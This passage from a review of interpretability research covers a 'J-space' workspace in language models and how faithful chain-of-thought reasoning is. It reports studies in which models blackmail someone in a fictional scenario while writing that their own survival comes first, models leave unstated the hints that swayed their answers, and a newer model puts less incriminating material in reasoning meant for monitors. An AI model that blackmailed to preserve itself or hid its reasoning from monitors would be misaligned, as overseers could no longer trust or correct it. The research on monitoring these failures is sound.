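| The remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

(In the first column, a swap succeeded if the new item reached the model's five most probable outputs. In the second, the new answer had to come first.)

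The J-space part produced most of the effect, although it accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance for the reported concepts and roughly 10 to 15 per cent for the middle steps. The last row suggests that the remainder works mainly by putting the concept back into the J-space at a later layer.

A shared workspace should also let different processes use the same content. The researchers swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about the capital, the language and the continent, and the model gave China's capital, language and continent. In the full test of sixteen kinds of question, 76 of 192 swaps worked at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps worked, but none of the 48 swaps of number words did. So the evidence for a format that any process can read is strong for countries and weak for numbers, which the model may represent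 in some other way.

Routine processing shouldn't need the workspace. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model then said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. This continuation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers made the swap only at the tokens of the question, so the model could have continued from the unchanged Spanish passage.

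A test with line lengths avoids this problem. The model can break lines at the right width, which requires some record of the number of characters. While it did so, the lens showed no numbers, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties at every position didn't move the line break. When the prompt asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model evidently has the count in both cases but puts it into the J-space only when the prompt asks for it.

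### What the model loses without it

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. With the widest range, performance on two-step reasoning fell to almost zero, and performance on analogy completion, summaries, translation and sonnets dropped well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification and picking the odd one out were nearly unaffected.

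The study concludes that the J-space supports flexible reasoning but isn't needed for shallow classification and recall. However, nearly all the tasks on which performance fell also require the model to produce the answer, while in nearly all the others it chooses from given options or copies from a text. Performance also fell on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, although elsewhere the study counts simple factual recall as automatic. Removing directions that stand for words may partly just make it harder for the model to come up with the right word. Multiple-choice analogies, such as the story about the mule, would help separate the two explanations.

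### Capacity, ignition and broadcast

The J-space works like a workspace only in the middle layers of the model. With layers numbered on a scale from 0 to 100, its readouts start to make sense at around layer 38 and turn into predictions of the next word at around layer 92. About 25 directions are active at once in that range, but many overlap in meaning. When the model read a list of unrelated words, about six of the words were present at any point across all the workspace layers combined, and only one or two at any single layer.

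According to the theory, information enters the brain's workspace abruptly, an event neuroscientists call ignition. To look for something similar in the model, the researchers replaced a country's name with a mixture of two countries' vectors and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the proportions. From around layer 38, they were close to the activations for one country or the other and switched sharply between them.

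The weights also seem biased towards J-space content. In the middle layers, feed-forward blocks amplify J-lens directions about ten times as strongly as random ones. A small group of attention heads specialises in passing this content from one position to another. Disabling these heads changed the model's most probable next word at only 5 per cent of positions, but it cut the rate of correct reports from 54 to 9 per cent in a test where the researchers inserted a concept and asked the model what it detected.

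Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the lens favours what they call coherent features, which are roughly directions in which a small change grows through the later layers and has a consistent effect. They say this preference explains earlier results, but leave open whether it has anything to do with a global workspace. This finding weakens the evidence from amplification in particular, since a lens that selects directions for their effect on later layers will naturally find directions that those layers amplify. It affects the ignition result less, because the main measurement there didn't use the lens.

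Anthropic also invited outside responses. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, call the finding a landmark but list several differences from the brain. The brain keeps its workspace active through loops between regions, which a transformer lacks within a single pass through its layers. They also expect the brain to have dedicated workspace neurons, whereas the J-space shares its units with everything else the model represents. These differences matter for claims about consciousness, but much less for explaining how a model answers a question. A response by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicates some of the findings on an open-weight model, so the evidence for them doesn't come only from Anthropic's own models.

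### A graph made of words

The lens can also supply the nodes for an attribution graph. Each node corresponds to a word, so it already has a label, and this method doesn't require training a transcoder. For the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the graph from Sonnet 4.5 has nodes for 21, "doubled", 42 and 49. Swapping "doubled" for "tripled" changed the answer from 49 to 70, the correct answer to (4 + 17) × 3 + 7. Replacing 42 with 63 made 70 (63 + 7) much more probable, while replacing 21 with 63 made 133 (63 × 2 + 7) more probable. The effect of 63 depended on which step it replaced, so inserting a number doesn't just make the model more likely to output that number.

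The graph shows almost nothing of how the model does the first addition. The node for 21 appears with the sum already done, and swapping 4 or 17 had essentially no effect. Most of the influence on the answer passes through remainder nodes, which collect whatever the J-space leaves out, so these graphs are much less complete than those built from transcoders. Gurnee and colleagues call these graphs the "verbalizable skeleton" of a computation.

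### How relevant information gets in

A shared workspace would make holistic reasoning easier to trace. When a conclusion may depend on anything in a long text, a researcher can't patch every position in every layer. But if the model gathers the results in one shared format, the researcher can read them there and swap them one at a time. This works on two-step questions when the unstated intermediate step is a single familiar concept.

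An analogy depends on how its concepts are related, which a list of concepts doesn't show. A readout of "dog", "cat" and "chase" would be the same whichever animal did the chasing. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens treats the workspace as a collection of separate concepts and can't show how the model binds them together. The model may still encode this binding, since McCoy and colleagues could move an adjective from one noun to another by editing the roles in a model's activations. The basic lens also has no direction for a concept that takes more than one token, such as "photosynthesis", though an extension in Gurnee and colleagues' study can find some of these.

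Fodor's deeper worry was how a reasoner finds the relevant information, which a workspace doesn't explain. The experiments with line lengths show that the question affects what enters the J-space, but Gurnee and colleagues have identified only fragments of the mechanism. Reading one attention head's weights through the lens shows that it matches British spellings such as "colour" with nearby names of Commonwealth countries, and then passes on the nationality. This explains why the head attends where it does, which a standard attribution graph leaves out, but the analysis covers only one head, whose function is unusually clear.

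In the line-length test, the question also told the model which property to consider, whereas a person reading about electrons can think of planets unprompted. Researchers could ask a model why electrons stay near the nucleus, without mentioning the solar system, and check whether "planet" or "sun" appears in the J-space before the answer. If either word did, they could swap it for something else to see whether the model was using the comparison. They would then have to trace backward to find what had put the word there, through the part of the activations outside the J-space, which accounts for more than 90 per cent of their variance.

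## Reasoning written out in steps

Language models can write out some of their reasoning as a chain of thought, which is the text a model writes before its answer. Reasoning models often write hundreds of sentences of it. The model takes its own text as input, so each step can build on earlier results. Researchers can read the whole chain of thought, but they still have to find out whether it produced the answer.

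### Why some problems need steps

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, give a formal reason why writing helps. They ask which tasks a transformer can learn from scratch, and propose that this depends on a task's globality. Roughly, globality is the smallest number of input tokens that a solver must look at together to learn anything useful about the answer, if it already knows how often each token occurs. Let $X$ be an input of length $n$, $Y$ the answer, $X[S]$ the tokens at a set of positions $S$, and $\hat{P}_X$ the token counts. The globality is the size of the smallest $S$ for which

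$$I(X[S], \hat{P}_X;\, Y) \ge n^{-c}$$

for some constant $c$. The mutual information $I$ measures how much the tokens and counts reduce uncertainty about the answer.

Their main example is the cycle task. Arrows connect $2n$ points in either one large loop or two loops of equal size, and the network has to say whether the arrows lead from one given point to another. With $n = 3$:

| | Arrows | Do they lead from A to D? |
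|---|---|---|
| One loop | A→B, B→C, C→D, D→E, E→F, F→A | Yes |
| Two loops | A→B, B→C, C→A, D→E, E→F, F→D | No |

Each point has one arrow in and one out in both cases, so counting arrows doesn't help. Neither does looking at two arrows, because A→B and B→C are equally likely in both cases. The solver also needs a third arrow, the one from C, to tell the cases apart. In general a solver needs at least $n$ arrows, so the globality grows with the problem. A small transformer with 10 million weights failed to learn the task within 100,000 training steps once $n$ reached 7.

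Abbe and colleagues prove that the globality of the cycle task is at least $n$. They also prove that a transformer can't efficiently learn to do better than guessing on a variant with one loop or three, given random starting weights and some technical limits on its size and training. More generally, they conjecture, with support from experiments, that a transformer can efficiently learn to do better than guessing if and only if the globality stays constant as the input grows.

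A scratchpad, which is space for intermediate steps, can remove the difficulty. In the two-loop example, the network writes A, B, C, A and then "no", because it is back at the start without having met D. To write each letter it only has to find one arrow. However, networks trained on paths of six steps failed on paths of twelve. An *inductive* scratchpad fixed this by hiding everything except the question $Q$ and the latest state:

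$$s_k = g(Q, s_{k-1})$$

The network then has to learn only one rule, $g$, which is to follow the arrow from the current point. The same idea let networks trained to add numbers of up to 10 digits add 18-digit numbers.

In these experiments the researchers chose the steps and trained the network to write them. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a scratchpad doesn't overcome the barrier if training gives no guidance about what to write, and they prove this for the variant. Reasoning models may avoid the problem because they are first trained on ordinary text, which contains many worked solutions.

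All of this concerns what a network can learn in training, not what people can explain. Parity, for example, is the task of determining whether a set of binary digits contains an odd number of ones. Every digit matters, so a large set gives the task high globality, and standard networks can't learn it efficiently from the answers alone. Yet the solution is easy to explain: go through the digits and keep track of "odd" or "even", much as the clerk kept a running total of the ship's cargo. The barrier therefore doesn't support Fodor's law, but it does suggest that when a network can't solve a problem in one pass, some of the intermediate results will have to appear in its text.

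### Analogies in steps

In *Step-by-step analogical reasoning in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested two explanations of why steps might help with analogies. The locality explanation is that each step is familiar from experience even when the whole combination is rare. The interference explanation is that similar items interfere with each other unless the solver deals with them one at a time.

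One experiment tested locality by training transformers on analogies between tokens, each with a position on a five-by-five grid. A is to B as C is to D if the step from A to B equals the step from C to D. For example, the step from (1, 1) to (2, 3) matches the step from (3, 2) to (4, 4). The transformers never saw the coordinates and had to infer them from the analogies. The tokens belonged to two groups. When analogies that mixed the groups made up less than a thousandth of the training data, the transformers struggled with new mixed analogies but still did well within each group. They also did well on mixed analogies if they first wrote a token for the relation between A and B and then applied that relation to C.

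This is good evidence for locality in a small network. The relation tokens were the same for both groups, so each half of the problem was familiar. But as in the other small-network studies, the researchers supplied a label for every relation.

The evidence from language models is weaker. Five Llama models did better on near analogies, such as "murder is to crime as gun is to weapon", than on far ones, such as "caffeine is to drug as rose is to flower". Asking the models to reason in steps tended to help with the far analogies, but there were only 30 of them, and Llama-2 70B got worse.

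For interference, Russin and colleagues combined two analogies in one puzzle and shuffled the words in the top-right cell.

| | |
|---|---|
| library, story | building, book |
| stable, layer | ? |

The answer is "horse, cake". A library holds books as a stable holds horses, and a building has stories as a cake has layers. The puzzle is hard because "library" suggests "building" and "story" suggests "book". In other puzzles, the words that resembled each other belonged together.

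In two experiments, with 26 and 54 people, misleading similarity made participants slower and less accurate. Some participants could use colours or hide words to consider one reading at a time. They did this more often on the misleading puzzles, but it made them slower and no more accurate than those who saw all the words at once. Participants who spent longer on the correct reading did better, but that may be because people who had already solved the puzzle stayed on that reading.

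Misleading similarity also hurt the language models that were good at single analogies. Prompting models to write out both readings before answering made them significantly worse, and other attempts with written steps were inconclusive. So interference affects both people and models, but these experiments don't show that reasoning in steps reduces it.

### Sentences as parts

A chain of thought gives researchers a new unit to test, the sentence. They can remove one, let the model continue from that point many times, and see how often the answer changes. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this with 100 continuations per sentence, using a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek.

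One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110, so the right answer is 19. The model starts out towards 20, and from sentence 6 to sentence 12 its chance of ending at 19 steadily falls. In sentence 13 it sets out to convert the number to decimal, and the chance jumps. The conversion gives 419,430, and

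$$\lfloor \log_2 419{,}430 \rfloor + 1 = 19$$

Making the model answer immediately after sentence 13 would miss the sentence's importance, because the model hasn't yet done the calculation.

Across 20 chains of thought on ten problems, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt changed the answer more than sentences that calculated. The answer can still depend on the calculations. Once the model has decided to convert to decimal, for example, it will usually do the same arithmetic in every continuation, so resampling one line of it changes little.

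Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, use a similar measure, the advantage of a step. If $s$ is the text so far and $a$ the next step, then

$$A(s, a) = P(\text{same final answer} \mid s, a) - P(\text{same final answer} \mid s)$$

In one geometry problem, two steps both begin "Alternatively, maybe" and raise the possibility of a mistake, and their wording doesn't make it obvious which one matters. One had no effect, while the other uncovered a sign error and raised the chance that the model would reach its final answer from about 52 to 94 per cent.

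Such steps are rare. In a small Qwen3 model with its thinking mode off, under 2 per cent of steps changed the chance by more than 10 points. They are also hard to measure, because an estimate near 50 per cent from 50 continuations has a standard error of about 7 points. The difference between two neighbouring estimates then has a standard error of about 10 points, as large as the effect. Du and colleagues therefore looked for lasting shifts across many steps. They then asked other language models to pick out the important steps from the text alone. The best model scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Training these models helped, but much less for correct solutions than for wrong ones.

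In the smallest model, the share of responses that were likely to be correct from the first step onward rose from 24 to 61 per cent with thinking mode on. Du and colleagues infer that more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". Their measure doesn't show this, because every continuation includes the rest of the written reasoning. A careful clerk adding a long column of figures will almost certainly get the sum right, but he doesn't know it before he starts. Du and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that a step can be logically necessary and still have zero advantage.

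### Removing, editing and patching steps

Deleting a sentence often changes nothing. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) attributes this to redundancy, since the model finds the same content elsewhere in the text. This resembles the self-repair that follows the removal of an attention head. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) dealt with the redundancy by resampling repeatedly until an idea stayed out of the text. In a fictional scenario where models blackmail someone, some models wrote that their own survival came first. These statements disappeared after one to four rounds of resampling, and their absence hardly affected the decision, although someone who only read the text would probably have blamed them for the blackmail. Planning sentences were harder to remove and affected the decision more.

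The result also depends on how researchers change the text. In the same study, sentences that researchers wrote to discourage blackmail had little effect, while sentences with similar meanings that the model had produced at that point could have a large one. Many chains of thought also end with a line stating the answer, and a model that follows an altered chain may only be copying that line. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) describes a test that keeps the correct steps but deletes the answer line or changes its number.

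The most direct evidence that written steps affect a model's answer comes from patching. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) patches the activations at a written step and predicts the new answer that should follow. In Qwen3-4B, the predicted answer appeared in 78.3 per cent of 851 cases, compared with at most 12.5 per cent when the patch was at a random position. Editing the text of the step produced the predicted answer more often, in 88.2 per cent of 873 cases, so a study that only edits text may overstate how much the model relies on the activations at that step. In a smaller model, patching became less effective as problems needed more steps.

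### Text after the answer is settled

Not all of the written reasoning contributes to the answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, find that a model often moves from temporary guesses to a stable answer in a single step, and that the text after this point does not change the answer's probability. Stopping the reasoning at that point shortened it by up to 55 per cent with negligible loss of performance.

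How early a model settles on an answer depends on the problem. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes on DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. On easy questions that mainly require recall, the probes could read the final answer from the activations long before the text revealed it. On hard science questions with several steps, the models' reasoning looked more genuine. Stopping the reasoning when the probe was confident saved up to 80 per cent of the tokens on the easy questions and 30 per cent on the hard ones. This fits the idea behind the scratchpad results, that the text matters most when the model can't reach the answer without it.

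### Hints that the model doesn't mention

A chain of thought may cause the answer and still omit something important. To test for this, researchers plant a hint in a multiple-choice question, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of such hints 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training.

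In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested twelve open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions, all of which came with hints towards a wrong answer. He assessed the same 10,276 changed answers in two ways. The table gives, for six of the models, the share of these answers in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

| Model | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords, then three other judges |
|---|---|---|
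| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |

The rates depend heavily on the judge. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of the twelve models by one method and first by the other, partly because the keyword method counts any mention of the hint, while Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. The rates also depend on the hint. Models acknowledged a claim of unauthorised access to the answer key 79.4 per cent of the time, but a claim about their own previous answer only 35.5 per cent of the time.

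Part of that last difference may be an artefact. Young counts a hint as influential whenever the answer changes to the one it suggests, but any change to a prompt can shift an answer. If this happened by chance in 3 per cent of the 5,976 trials for each type of hint, the model would have had no influence to report in about 180 cases per type. Those cases would make up 28 per cent of the 650 counted as influenced by hints about a previous answer, but only 6 per cent of the 3,232 for hints about unauthorised access. Adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length in place of the hint would show how often answers shift by chance.

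Macar and colleagues studied how a hint affects reasoning that doesn't mention it. They chose 40 questions on which a hint clearly changed the answers, and for each took one chain of thought that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the question without the hint, followed by the beginning of that chain, and let it continue. The more of the chain they included, the more often the model arrived at the hinted answer, usually without a sudden jump at any one sentence. With a hint, the models also wrote "Wait" 30 per cent less often. The written steps therefore carry the hint's influence and lead to the answer, but a reader can't see why the model chose them.

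Du and colleagues seem to find the opposite. On 100 questions of moral judgement, 58 per cent of a small model's responses contained at least one step that changed the probability of its answer, but only 15 per cent did when the prompt included a cue. The two results are compatible because Du and colleagues left the cue in the prompt, so it influenced every continuation again and the answer stayed the same whatever the model had written. Removing the cue, as Macar and colleagues did, shows how much of its influence has passed into the text.

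Newer models' written reasoning may not be easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, though this finding rests largely on tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring.

### Which comparison to try

A chain of thought explains holistic reasoning best when the model can't solve the problem in one pass, each step follows from the question and earlier steps by a rule that people can state, and changing a step changes the answer as the rule predicts. A network that solves the cycle task with an inductive scratchpad nearly meets these conditions. Its answer depends on arrows all over the graph, but it writes out the whole route, and the rule for extending the route can be stated in a few words.

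In the cycle task, the researchers chose the method in advance, but other problems require the network to choose one. In the base-16 example, sentence 12 shows that the model was going to check its answer of 20, and sentence 13 shows how it got 19. The text doesn't explain why the model converted to decimal when it could have checked its answer in other ways. Part of the reason may be chance, because models usually pick each token at random according to its probability. If the model made this conversion in 30 out of 100 continuations, an account of the network could explain why the probability was 30 per cent, but there might be nothing more to explain about why it happened this time.

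Models largely settle some choices before they write anything. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained probes to predict whether a model would call an external tool, and in some cases the probes could predict this before the model's first word of reasoning. Pushing the activations along the direction for that decision changed the model's behaviour in 7 to 79 per cent of examples, depending on the model and the test. The text that followed often justified the new decision.

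Choosing a tool from a short list is much simpler than finding an analogy among everything a model has learned, so the result may not carry over. Researchers could test this by asking a model why electrons stay near the nucleus. If it wrote "think of the planets" and then matched the sun with the nucleus, they could resample from just before that sentence and prevent any mention of planets. A worse explanation would mean that the original one depended on the comparison. If the model had written several comparisons and rejected all but one, the text would also show part of how it chose the analogy.

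Even then, the text wouldn't show how the model found the candidates, because the network has to make the word "planets" probable before the model can write it.
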